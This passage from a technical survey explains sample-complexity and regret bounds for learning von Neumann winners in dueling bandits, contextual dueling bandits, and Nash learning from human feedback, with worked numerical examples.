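|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.58 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The winner mixes all five options, playing options 1 and 5 with probability 24.6% each, option 3 with 47.5%, and options 2 and 4 with 1.6% each. If option 5's margin over option 1 were 0.62 instead of 0.58, the winner would be an even mixture of options 2, 3 and 5. Every margin is at least 0.3 in absolute value, so a few hundred duels per pair would be enough to learn which option wins each pair, but not which options the winner uses. Telling 0.58 from 0.62 with 95% confidence takes at least about 1,700 duels between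 options 1 and 5. As before, confusing the two cases is harmless, since each winner has an exploitability of less than 0.01 on the other matrix.

This can happen because the weights are no longer single margins. With five options, the weight of option 2 is proportional, up to sign, to

P(1,3)·P(4,5) − P(1,4)·P(3,5) + P(1,5)·P(3,4).

Such an expression is a Pfaffian, the square root of a determinant up to sign. In the matrix above, its three terms are 0.09, 0.09 and −0.174, which add up to 0.006. Large margins can thus nearly cancel and leave an option with a tiny weight.

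Lu and Kijima describe this sensitivity with a number φ, computed from the inverses of matrices closely related to P. It is large when one of these matrices has a determinant close to zero. If the learner's estimates of the margins are all within e of the truth, and the estimated winner also uses every option, each of its weights is within φ·e of the true value. In the example φ is about 197, so an error of 0.001 in the margins can change a weight by up to 20 percentage points.

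If the smallest weight is π, every weight stays positive as long as e is below π/φ. This leads to an upper bound of order

(φ/π)²·ln(K/δ) rounds.

The learner may also answer no whenever some weight is below a chosen threshold α, which avoids an unlimited search when π is tiny. The larger of π and α then replaces π in the bound. The proof also requires a known upper limit on φ, which replaces φ in the guarantee.

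The lower bound is much smaller, of order max{1/α², φ²}·ln(1/δ). It comes from matrices like the one above, and Lu and Kijima verified the φ² term by computer algebra for odd K from 5 to 19. When φ is about 1/α, the upper bound is of order 1/α⁴ and the lower bound is of order 1/α².

The upper bound is very loose in the example. For δ = 0.05, the rule based on π/φ needs about 2 billion rounds of ten duels each, but about 1.5 million are enough if we check the Pfaffians directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, that many rounds put every estimated margin within 0.0028 of the truth, and errors that small cannot change the sign of the sum of 0.006 or of the corresponding sums for the other options. Choosing pairs adaptively might reduce the number further, but Lu and Kijima leave that to future work, along with the harder task of finding the support when it doesn't contain every option.

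### Low bias with fewer samples

A method for games of any size comes from Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*. It estimates an equilibrium by solving a series of linear programs and does not require the equilibrium to be unique. For a K×K matrix, it needs on the order of

K²/(ε·min{g², σ₀², σ³})

samples, up to a logarithmic factor, to produce an estimate with bias ε. The number g measures how easily the learner can identify a support. It is the smallest positive loss that a player suffers at equilibrium when some set of actions is unavailable. The other two constants measure how far the linear equations for the weights are from having no unique solution.

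The method first finds a support:

1. Sample every entry equally often and compute the value of the estimated game.
2. Remove one of the row player's actions and compute the value again. If it is unchanged, leave the action out.
3. Continue through the remaining actions, then do the same for the column player while checking that the equations for the weights still have a unique solution.

Near ties increase the number of samples this stage needs. In the three-option example with b = 0.02, a player that cannot use option 2 can reduce its exploitability only to 0.0099, so g is at most about b/2. The number of samples grows with 1/g², so finding the support also takes on the order of 1/b² samples.

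The second stage estimates the winner's weights. These solve a set of linear equations, which require the winner's payoff to be the same against every action in its support. After each new sample, the method updates its estimate of the equations and solves them again. It also keeps a running total of its past solutions' errors in each equation and adjusts the next solution to compensate. The final answer is the average of these solutions. With n samples in this stage, its bias is of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors, while a typical random error would be of order 1/√n.

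Bias is the difference between a learner's average answer over many runs and the von Neumann winner. A learner can have no bias and still give a bad answer in every run. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner could hold no duels and output "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors" with probability one third each. Its average answer is the von Neumann winner, so it has no bias. But each of its answers loses every duel against one of the options, so its exploitability is always 1.

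Low bias is enough if the opponent must choose its option before the run and the learner uses each run's answer for only one duel, because the opponent then faces the average answer. If the learner instead keeps using the mixture from one run, low bias is not enough, because an opponent can exploit that run's random error.

Averaging the answers of several independent runs reduces the random error, but the extra runs remove the advantage in sample size. Suppose a run with n samples has a typical error of 1/√n. A run of about 1/ε samples then has an error of about √ε, and reducing that to ε takes about 1/ε runs, or 1/ε² samples in total. For ε = 0.01, that means 100 runs of 100 samples each, with constants set to 1. Jiang and Zhang point out that their bound doesn't contradict the 1/ε² lower bound for ε-Nash equilibria, and that guaranteeing low exploitability with high probability would require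 running their method several times.

### Playing the winner of a plausible matrix

A learner can also approach a mixed winner without deciding on its support. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026) analyse one such method in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*. It first observes every matrix entry once. In each later round, it draws a random matrix that is plausible given the data, computes an equilibrium of that matrix, and plays it for both players. Entries with few observations vary more between draws, so the method keeps exploring them while they could affect the equilibrium.

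Abe and colleagues add up, over T rounds, how much each player could have gained by switching to its best reply. For a fixed game with a unique equilibrium, this total is of order √T if the equilibrium is mixed and log T if it is pure. In the mixed case, they find the exact limit of the total divided by √T, which depends only on the equilibrium strategies and the standard deviation σ of the noise. In rock-paper-scissors, this limit is about 8.3σ. Margins involving unused options contribute only lower-order terms, as in the earlier regret bounds based on support size.

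The limit is larger when the winner plays some options very rarely. In the three-option example with b = 0.02, it is about 23σ, because the method plays option 2 in only about 1.2% of rounds and so learns option 2's margins slowly. Reducing the average gain per round to a very small value takes nearly eight times as many rounds as in rock-paper-scissors. If losing duels during learning doesn't matter, sampling all three pairs equally avoids this slowdown.

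These results show that this particular method has total regret of order √T on every fixed matrix with a mixed winner. They do not settle whether regret of that order is unavoidable, because the lower bound for all methods again allows the matrix to depend on T. The theorems also assume normally distributed noise, whereas a duel has only two outcomes.

In simulations with six kinds of games, including random ones with 50 actions per player, the method had a smaller average total after 100,000 observations than either an algorithm based on confidence bounds or a recent method designed to make the current strategies converge. On the two games with a unique mixed equilibrium, the total approached the predicted limit.

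### The open problem

In *Open Problem* (2025), Maiti asked for the optimal instance-dependent number of samples to find an approximate Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. An answer would replace the worst-case rate with a formula that depends on the payoff matrix as well as ε, and would include a proof that no method can use fewer samples. Such formulas exist for games with two actions per player. When the equilibrium is a single pair of actions, methods from Ito and colleagues and from MidSearch identify it with a nearly optimal number of samples. Matching upper and lower bounds are not known for general games with mixed equilibria.

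Nobody appears to have solved the problem as of early December 2026. Jiang and Zhang's bound covers games of any size, but it concerns bias and has no matching lower bound. Jiang had already announced the same rate at NeurIPS 2025 in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization with Noisy Feedback*. Abe and colleagues' results describe how one method performs while it learns, but they don't establish the fewest samples any method needs. Zhang solved a different open problem, about Nash regret.

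## When the best option depends on context

In the problems so far, the learner looks for one winner to use in every round. But a search engine may do better with one ranker for short queries and another for long ones. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a context x, such as a query and facts about the user, before it chooses two options to duel. Dudík and colleagues introduced the von Neumann winner with this setting in mind. They showed that a learner can consider an enormous number of rules for using the context without needing many more duels, though keeping the computation manageable is harder.

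### The policy matrix

Each round has its own context x and preference matrix P, which come from a fixed but unknown joint distribution. The learner sees x but not P.

A policy is a rule π that assigns an option π(x) to every context x, and the learner works with some class Π of policies. For example, Π could be the set of decision trees that pick one of ten options after three successive yes/no questions, each taken from a list of 20. Each tree has seven places for a question and eight for an option, so Π contains 20⁷·10⁸, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁷, trees.

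Policies can duel just as options can. Take a random context, let each policy choose its option there, and hold a duel between the two options. The expected margin of policy π over policy ρ is

M(π,ρ) = E[P(π(x), ρ(x))],

where the average is over contexts and matrices. These margins form the policy matrix M, which has one row and one column for every policy in Π. It is skew-symmetric because P is, so the existence proof from the first section applies to it unchanged. A von Neumann winner is now a probability distribution W over policies that beats or ties every policy in Π. To use it, the learner draws a policy from W in each round and follows it. Many of the trees above are the same rule with the questions in a different order, which is one reason why Dudík and colleagues wanted a winner that clones cannot affect.

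### A winner in a class and a winner in each context

The winner depends on which policies are in Π. Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and two equally likely contexts with these margins:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| C over A | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If Π contains only the three policies that ignore the context ("always A", "always B" and "always C"), M consists of the averages in the last column. These averages form a cycle with equal margins, so the winner plays each policy a third of the time. Neither context contains a cycle, since A beats both other options in context 1 and C does in context 2. No policy in Π beats the even mixture, but a policy outside Π that plays A in context 1 and C in context 2 beats it by 0.27 on average.

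If Π contains every possible policy, a von Neumann winner must also be a winner in each context. The strongest opponent can then choose its option separately for each context, so the exploitability of W is the average of its exploitability in each context. Because none of these values is negative, their average is zero only if W is unbeatable in every context, apart from contexts with probability zero.

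With n contexts and K options there are Kⁿ policies, so this is feasible only for small n. A search engine rarely gets the same query from the same user twice, so its learner must either restrict the policy class Π or assume something about how the margins vary with the context. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes language model training as a contextual dueling bandit with no restriction on Π.

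Learning a separate winner for each context helps more on some data than on others. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, compared ten language models on 8,742 prompts, using preferences from three judges. When they used the same mixture of models for every prompt, the best opponent for each prompt beat it by an average margin of 0.423. Their method, NashEval, learns a separate mixture for each prompt from logged comparisons and reduced this margin to 0.380. The best method that used the prompt but assumed transitive preferences reached 0.395, so most of the modest improvement came from using the context. With five driving agents in 256 settings, the margin was 0.105 for a single mixture, 0.099 for the transitive method and 0.066 for NashEval, so most of the improvement came from allowing cyclic preferences.

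### Sparring over policies

The simplest of the three algorithms in the 2015 paper, SparringEXP4.P, extends sparring to policies. Each of the two copies keeps a weight for every policy in Π. When a context arrives, a copy plays each option with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by policies that choose it, apart from a little exploration. After the duel, it calculates the option's credit as Exp3 does and gives that credit to every policy that would have played the same option, so one duel provides evidence about a large part of the class.

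Regret now compares the learner's choices with the best policy in Π:

R(T) = max over π in Π of ½·Σₜ [Pₜ(π(xₜ),aₜ) + Pₜ(π(xₜ),bₜ)],

where aₜ and bₜ are the options in round t. With probability at least 1 − δ, SparringEXP4.P has regret of order

√(KT·ln(|Π|/δ)).

This holds even if an adversary picks the contexts and preference matrices. An algorithm that treated policies as unrelated options would have a bound of order √(|Π|·T).

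As before, the average of the copies' play is an ε-approximate winner after on the order of K·ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² duels. With the constant from the earlier table, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, learning over the class of 10¹⁷ decision trees takes about 6.2 million duels. This is about seven times the 860,000 needed for ten options without context.

However, the running time grows in proportion to |Π|. At a billion updates per second, a single round with the decision trees would take each copy about four years.

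### Estimating the policy matrix from random duels

The other two algorithms avoid listing the policies. They start with m rounds of uniform exploration, in which the learner ignores the context and duels a random pair of options. Suppose K = 10 and option 3 beats option 7 in round i. The learner writes down a 10×10 table P̂ᵢ that is zero everywhere except in row 3 and column 7, where it enters K² = 100. That pair had a 1 in 100 chance of being the one in the duel, so on average each entry equals the true margin. The estimate of M(π,ρ) is then

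M̂(π,ρ) = (1/m)·Σᵢ P̂ᵢ(π(xᵢ), ρ(xᵢ)).

Each duel counts towards every pair of policies that would have chosen those two options in that context.

An entry is ±K² with probability 1/K² and otherwise zero, so its variance is at most K², and the average of m entries has a typical error of K/√m. Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, and a union bound over all |Π|² pairs show that every entry of M̂ is within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

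m = O(K²·ln(|Π|/δ)/ε²)

duels. By the argument for ordinary preference matrices, an approximate solution of the estimated game is then an approximate winner of the true one.

This is K times the order for sparring, but the constants are smaller. If the learner never duels an option with itself and makes M̂ skew-symmetric, Bernstein's inequality gives about 760,000 duels for the decision trees with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, compared with 6.2 million for sparring. With only ten options, estimating the matrix has the better proven guarantee here too. It also suits large commercial systems. Dudík and colleagues point out that these often lack the infrastructure to keep changing how they explore.

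### Solving a game too large to write down

The matrix M̂ has 10¹⁷ rows, but it comes from only m duels. All that matters about a policy is which options it chooses in the m observed contexts. Dudík and colleagues therefore represent each policy π by a vector v(π) of length mK. The vector has a block of K entries for each context, with 1/√m in the position of the option that π chooses and zeros elsewhere. If B is the matrix with P̂₁, …, P̂ₘ along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, then

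M̂(π,ρ) = v(π)ᵀ·B·v(ρ).

A mixture W corresponds to the weighted average of its policies' vectors. Finding the winner of M̂ therefore means solving

max over w min over u of wᵀ·B·u,

where w and u range over all weighted averages of policy vectors. With 760,000 duels and ten options these vectors have 7.6 million entries, most of them zero.

There are still far too many policy vectors to list, so the algorithms use a classification oracle, a procedure that takes a loss for every option in every observed context and returns the policy in Π with the lowest total loss. This is an ordinary classification problem, with contexts as examples and options as labels, in which some mistakes have larger losses than others. Finding the best reply to a mixture takes one call to the oracle. Assuming such an oracle is an idealisation, because practical classification algorithms may miss the best policy.

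SparringFPL runs two copies of the Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader algorithm against each other on the collected data, without any new duels. At each step, a copy adds up how every option in every context would have done against the other copy's past policies, adds random noise, and calls the oracle to find the best policy. The output is an even mixture of all the policies that one copy played.

ProjectedGD keeps a single mixture of policies and improves it gradually. At each step, the oracle finds the policy that does best against the mixture, and the algorithm shifts the mixture's vector slightly in the direction that does better against that policy. The shifted vector may not correspond to any mixture of policies, so the algorithm uses more oracle calls to find a nearby vector that does.

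Here is how the three algorithms compare, with L = ln(|Π|/δ) and constants omitted:

| | Duels for an ε-approximate winner | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparringEXP4.P | K·L/ε² | √(KT·L) | Updates every policy's weight in each round |
| SparringFPL | K²·L/ε² | K^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·L^(1/3) | K⁶·L/ε⁴ oracle calls |
| ProjectedGD | K²·L/ε² | K^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·L^(1/3) | K⁸/ε⁴ oracle calls |

The regret of the oracle methods grows as T^(2/3) because they explore only in the first m rounds. Those rounds add at most m to the regret, and each later round adds about K·√(L/m). The best m makes the two totals roughly equal, at about K^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·L^(1/3) each. For the decision trees and 100 million rounds, with all constants set to 1, this regret bound is about 3.5 million, compared with 206,000 for SparringEXP4.P.

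The algorithms are efficient in the theoretical sense because the number of oracle calls they make is polynomial in K and 1/ε. With constants set to 1, though, SparringFPL makes about 420 billion calls for the decision trees with ε = 0.1, and ProjectedGD makes about a trillion. Each call trains a classifier on all the observed contexts. ProjectedGD makes fewer calls than SparringFPL when there are few options. If the same trees choose between two options, ProjectedGD makes about 2.6 million calls and SparringFPL about 19 million.

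### Predicting the margins

These results left open whether an algorithm could be computationally efficient and also reach the √T rate. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, showed that one can under an assumption called realizability. Their learner uses a class F of functions that predict the whole preference matrix from the context, instead of searching through policies. Realizability means that one function in F gives the true expected matrix f*(x) for every context x. This restricts how margins depend on the context but does not require transitivity.

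The learner makes its predictions with a regression oracle, which predicts the margin between two options in a given context and updates after each result. Under realizability, the sum of the oracle's squared errors over T rounds is at most a known bound, S(T). This bound is of order ln|F| for a finite class F and d·ln(T/d) for linear functions of d features.

Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, adapts a method for ordinary contextual bandits from *Beyond UCB* (2020). In each round it does the following:

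1. Observe the context and ask the oracle to predict the margin Ŷ(i,b) for every pair of options.
2. Find a probability distribution p such that, for every option i, Σ_b Ŷ(i,b)·p(b) + 2/(γ·p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ.
3. Draw both options independently from p, hold the duel, and give the result to the oracle.

The sum in step 2 is the predicted margin of option i over the mixture p, so no option can have a predicted margin above 5K/γ. The other term makes the learner keep trying every option, though less often if the option seems weak. With K = 10 and γ = 1,000, an option predicted to lose to the mixture by 0.2 must have a probability of at least 0.8%, and one predicted to tie with it must have at least 4%. Saha and Krishnamurthy use the minimax theorem to prove that a suitable p exists whenever γ is at least 2K. A learner can find it by solving a convex problem with K constraints.

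If the predictions are wrong, the learner plays the options concerned often enough to correct them. In each round, the regret is at most 5K/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared error of the prediction for the duel. Adding this up over T rounds gives 5KT/γ + γ·S(T)/4, and the best choice of γ gives

regret ≤ √(5KT·S(T)).

With ten options and a linear function of 50 features, for which S(T) = d·ln(T/d), the regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 2.7 million rounds. Without context, the method is less efficient than sparring. Its regret is of order √(K³T), up to logarithms, because it has to learn the whole preference matrix.

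In this theorem, Saha and Krishnamurthy compare the learner in each round with the best option for that context. An opponent chooses that option knowing the learner's probabilities but not which options it will draw. This best-response regret is the sum of the learner's exploitability over the contexts it meets. It is a stricter measure than regret against a class of policies, because it is at least as large as the regret against any finite class Π, up to a term of order √(T·ln(|Π|/δ)).

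Without realizability, no learner can guarantee that best-response regret grows more slowly than T. In the two-context example, a model that ignores the context would learn only the average margins. MinMaxDB would then settle near the even mixture of A, B and C, and its best-response regret would grow by about 0.27 per round. Sparring can still keep regret against a fixed class of policies low, whatever the preferences are.

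### Models that describe single options

The linear version of MinMaxDB requires features of each pair of options. *GL-LowPopArt* (2025) calls it unrealistic to know features of all pairs that determine the preferences in this way, and favours a model that needs features of single options only. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, analyse this model for contextual duels. If φ(x,a) is a list of d numbers that describes option a in context x, the model is

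Pr(a beats b in context x) = μ(φ(x,a)ᵀ·Θ·φ(x,b)),

where Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric d×d matrix and μ is a known increasing function, such as the logistic function, that turns the result into a probability.

Two features per option are enough to produce a cycle. For example, rock, paper and scissors can be equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with 1 and −1 off the diagonal of Θ. The expression inside μ is then the sine of the angle from one option to the other. If μ is the logistic function, each option beats the next one around the circle 70% of the time and loses to the one after that.

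Lee and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d²·√(T/C), up to logarithms, where C measures how well an exploration policy covers all directions in the feature space. The bound doesn't depend on the number of options, K, but because C is at most 1/d, it is at least of order d^(2.5)·√T. MinMaxDB can learn the same kind of model by using the d² products of two options' features. If μ is linear, MinMaxDB's bound is then of order d·√(KT), so Lee and colleagues' bound is smaller only if K exceeds about d³, or 125,000 options for 50 features.

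Their regret also counts only one of the two choices in each duel. The counted player always uses the equilibrium of the current estimate, while the other keeps exploring. Counting one choice makes sense for a learner that will deploy only the counted player's policy, but not for a search engine whose users see both options. Under the definition of regret used for sparring, the exploring player's choices could add regret proportional to T.

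In *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games*, Xiang, Wang and Cai (2026) also allow cycles and study a wider class of zero-sum games, including one in which two hotels compete on price. They model each payoff as a linear function of the context, with separate coefficients for each pair of actions. Their algorithm computes an equilibrium of the estimated game for each new context, and they prove that its regret grows more slowly than T.

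### Near ties between policies

Two policies that choose the same option in 98% of contexts tie exactly in those contexts, so the margin between them is at most 0.02. A large policy class contains many such pairs. For example, changing the option at one leaf of a 64-leaf decision tree affects under 2% of contexts on average.

The margin is often much smaller still. Suppose the context is a number x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and option B beats option A by x − 0.5, so A is better when x is below 0.5. Each policy chooses A when x is below some threshold and B when x is above it. The best threshold is 0.5. A policy with a threshold of 0.52 differs from the best one on 2% of contexts, and B's average margin in those contexts is only 0.01. The margin between the two policies is therefore 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002.

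A learner that compared these two policies in random contexts would need about 150 million duels to decide with 95% confidence which is better. If it used only the contexts in which the policies disagree, the simple majority rule would need about 60,000 duels. Such contexts appear only once in 50 rounds, so collecting those duels would take about three million rounds.

If the thresholds are a distance h apart, this method takes about 24/h³ rounds to tell the best policy from its neighbour. That is 24 billion rounds for 1,001 thresholds between 0 and 1, and about a billion times as many for a million thresholds. If the margin is known to rise linearly with x, a learner can use duels from every context to locate the point where the margin crosses zero. This takes only on the order of 1/h² rounds, or about a trillion for a million thresholds with constants set to 1.

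With 1,001 thresholds, choosing the wrong neighbour gives a policy with an exploitability of only 0.0000005. A learner that only needs an ε-approximate winner can ignore such small differences. The bound on its number of comparisons grows with ln(|Π|/δ), so going from a thousand thresholds to a million less than doubles it. In most large classes, it is therefore feasible to find an approximate winner but not to identify the exact one.

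The instance-dependent regret bounds from earlier sections don't help either if the learner treats policies as options. The bound of Ito and colleagues contains the sum of 1/Δ over all options the winner doesn't use. Each margin Δ is at most 1, so with 10¹⁷ policies this sum is enormous even without near ties.

Near ties also make it harder to design an efficient algorithm that doesn't assume realizability. Saha and Krishnamurthy give an example with three policies, a, b and c, in which a always beats b, b beats c by a tiny margin ε, and a ties with c. To measure how exploitable c is, the learner must duel b against c, and each such duel adds ½ to its regret because a would have beaten b. Existing proofs for ordinary contextual bandits with a classification oracle rely on accurate estimates of how far every policy falls short of the best. In this example, estimating that accurately would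 make the regret grow in proportion to T. Sparring avoids the problem because it can stop playing b. Saha and Krishnamurthy conclude that achieving √T regret with such an oracle will require new techniques, but they don't rule it out.

*Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gives an algorithm for ordinary contextual bandits that may help with the dueling problem. With N policies, its regret is of order √(KT·ln(2N))·ln(2KT), even when an adversary sets the losses, provided the adversary fixes them all before play begins. Earlier methods with an oracle had reached only T^(2/3). The number of oracle calls is polynomial in T, K and ln(2N), and the learner must be able to draw extra contexts. The theorem does not cover sparring, in which two copies of the algorithm play against each other, because each copy's losses depend on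 how the other has responded to its earlier choices.

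## What replaces the number of options in Nash learning from human feedback

A language model chooses among all the texts it could write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so a bound of order K/ε² duels is useless. The main contextual bounds in the previous section still contain K, and the K/ε² lower bound still applies if preferences can take any form, because a single hidden response might beat all the others. Theorems about Nash learning from human feedback therefore assume that a model can generalize from the responses people have compared to those nobody has compared. Three other quantities then replace K: the number of candidate preference models, the dimension of that class, and coverage, which measures how well the collected pairs represent those that the equilibrium and its challengers produce.

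### From human comparisons to an equilibrium

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. Training has two stages:

1. Fit a preference model. This is a language model that reads a post and two summaries and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. Munos and colleagues trained it on 92,820 human comparisons.
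2. Train the policy by self-play. The current policy writes one summary of a post and an opponent writes another. The preference model estimates the first summary's chance of winning, and the policy becomes more likely to write it if that chance is above one half. Munos and colleagues ran 10,000 such training steps.

In Nash-MD, the main algorithm in "Nash Learning from Human Feedback", the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial one. A penalty, discussed in the next section, also keeps the policy close to the initial one. A language model draws its responses at random, so a single network can represent a mixed winner.

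The first stage of the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually fits a reward model instead. This gives each response its own score r and assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a beats b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). A preference model can represent cycles, which such scores cannot, because it takes both responses as input together. On held-out summaries, the preference model agreed with the human choice about 78% of the time and a reward model of the same size about 76%, so the extra flexibility made little difference there.

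Munos and colleagues then used PaLM 2, a much larger language model, to compare summaries from 14 policies. One Nash-MD policy beat all 13 others, which makes it the Condorcet winner among the 14. It beat the RLHF policy 60% of the time. Its exploitability could still be large, because exploitability also depends on policies that nobody trained.

### Human labels and model queries

Only the first stage uses human labels. In the second, the policy learns by querying the fitted model, so running self-play for longer takes more computing time but no new labels.

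Theorems about the speed of self-play bound the error after a given number of rounds of the second stage, and they assume the preference model is exact. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game at a rate of 1/T over T rounds, and their bound does not contain the number of responses.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that self-play needs only one copy of a learning algorithm. Because the margins are skew-symmetric, two copies that start the same and see the same margins would make the same updates, so the second is redundant. If the algorithm has regret Reg(T) against any sequence of losses, the average of its policies is a 2·Reg(T)/T-approximate winner by the paper's measure. The factor of two arises because this measure counts both players' possible gains, while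 the exploitability of the average is at most Reg(T)/T.

This theorem assumes full feedback, meaning the algorithm learns after each round how every option would have done against its current policy. The standard Hedge algorithm then has regret of at most √(2T·ln K), so 2·ln K/ε² rounds are enough. For 10⁴⁵⁰ responses and ε = 0.1, that is only about 207,000 rounds, but each round uses the expected margins of all 10⁴⁵⁰ responses. A fitted model can estimate any of these on request, but people cannot supply them. The huge number of responses is therefore much more of a problem for learning the margins than for solving the game once a model of them exists.

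In practice, Swamy and colleagues sample several behaviours from the current policy, compare every pair, and reward each behaviour by its share of wins. They tested this on simulated control tasks, including one where combining several groups of raters produced cyclic preferences. Their method consistently found the mixed winner, while a method based on a reward model always converged to a deterministic policy. The preferences were simulated, so the result shows that self-play can find a mixture but does not show how many human labels it would take. The theorem also requires a convex set of policies and an algorithm with guaranteed low regret over that set. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their policies, and ordinary gradient training does not guarantee low regret.

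The labels affect the final policy only through the preference model's errors. Let M(ρ,π) be the true expected margin of a challenger ρ over the trained policy π, and M̂(ρ,π) the margin according to the model. Then

max over ρ of M(ρ,π) ≤ max over ρ of M̂(ρ,π) + max over ρ of [M(ρ,π) − M̂(ρ,π)].

More self-play reduces the first term on the right, but only better data or a better model reduces the second. If the model underestimates some challenger by 0.1, a policy that is unbeatable according to the model's predictions may still lose to that challenger by 0.1. The earlier lemma about errors in the preference matrix required every entry to be accurate, whereas here the errors only need to be small on average over the pairs that π and each challenger produce.

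Test accuracy is a poor measure of this error. If every pair had a margin of 0.56, a perfect model would agree with individual human choices only 78% of the time. A model that predicted the right winner but the wrong margin for every pair would also score 78%, even though the weights of a mixed winner depend on the margins.

Munos and colleagues also describe a variant without a preference model, in which a person compares the two responses at every step. This avoids the preference model's errors, but every query then needs a human label, and training has to wait for it.

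If preferences come from a reward, a learner can avoid asking a person at every step. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, give a method that keeps every reward function that is consistent with past answers. It asks for new comparisons only when these functions disagree about a behaviour, and it always compares that behaviour with the same fixed reference. The number of human comparisons depends on how hard the reward is to learn and how accurate it must be for the training algorithm, but not on how many behaviours the algorithm tries. A fixed reference is not enough when preferences can be cyclic. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that knows only how each move does against rock can't infer how paper does against scissors.

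### The size and dimension of the model class

Suppose the learner has a finite class F of candidate preference models, one of which is exactly right. Maximum likelihood selects the candidate that gives the observed labels the highest probability. With n labels, the selected candidate's average squared error on pairs like those in the data is of order ln(|F|/δ)/n, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The size of the class enters only through its logarithm because the chance that a particular bad candidate fits the data better than the true one falls exponentially with n.

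For a large network, even the logarithm is very large. A model with 3 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 48 billion possible settings, so ln|F| is about 33 billion. Dividing by 92,820 labels gives a squared error of about 360,000, but the squared error in a margin can't exceed 4. The preference model of Munos and colleagues had 3 billion parameters and reached 78% accuracy, so counting candidates this way greatly overstates how much data such a model needs. The count doesn't include what a pretrained network has already learned about text.

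A small error on the collected pairs also doesn't guarantee a small error on the pairs that a challenger produces. The eluder dimension measures how often a learner can fit the earlier pairs well and still be wrong about a new one. It is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for some number ε′ no smaller than the chosen accuracy, there are two candidates at every step whose squared differences on the earlier pairs add up to at most ε′², but which differ by at least ε′ on the next pair.

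If K options have arbitrary margins, the margin of each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs can't be predicted from the others, so this dimension is of order K². If the margin is a linear function of d features of a pair, the dimension is about d, up to logarithms. In a linear version of the model that Lee and colleagues use, with 50 features per response, the skew-symmetric matrix contains 50·49/2 = 1,225 unknown numbers, so the dimension is about 1,225 however many responses there are.

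Wang and colleagues use this dimension to bound the number of comparisons needed to find a von Neumann winner. Their setting is more general than a single choice. An agent takes a series of actions, and a person compares two complete sequences. They reduce the problem to a game between two players, each of whom controls a separate copy of the agent's environment and receives a reward when a person prefers its sequence. Let D be the eluder dimension of F. Under standard conditions on the environment, a learner finds a policy with exploitability at most ε after on the order of

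D·ln|F|/ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, plus a similar term for learning how the environment responds to actions. For a language model, the environment is just the text so far, and each action adds a known token to it, so the main difficulty is learning the preferences.

The bound is informative for linear models with few features but not for networks that can memorise their training data. Suppose a network can fit any labels on a list of a million distinct pairs. Then for each pair in the list, two settings of its parameters can agree on all the earlier pairs and disagree on that one, so its eluder dimension is at least a million. With ln|F| at 33 billion, ε = 0.1 and constants set to 1, the bound is above 10¹⁸ comparisons. The assumption that some candidate is exactly right is also doubtful, because the true margins depend on who the labellers are and how carefully they read.

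Wang and colleagues need no preference model when people judge only the final state. In their example, a robot has to clean a kitchen, and people judge how the kitchen looks at the end. The method is sparring, except that each copy of the learning algorithm chooses a whole sequence of actions instead of one option. Each copy controls a robot, a person compares the two kitchens, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser 0. If the algorithm's regret over N episodes is at most β·N^(1−c) for any sequence of rewards, then (4β/ε)^(1/c) episodes are enough, with one human comparison in each.

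For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps, an existing algorithm gives a bound of S²·A·H³/ε² comparisons, up to logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 4 billion with constants set to 1. Language models satisfy the assumption about final states because a response is the final state of its own generation. But every possible text is then a separate state, so S exceeds 10⁴⁵⁰. For environments that are linear in d features, Wang and colleagues obtain a bound of d⁷·H¹⁴/ε⁷, which does not depend on S but is 10²⁸ when d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

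### Why covering the winner is not enough

All these bounds apply when the learner chooses which responses people compare. Often the learner has only offline data, meaning comparisons collected beforehand, usually between responses from an initial model called the reference policy.

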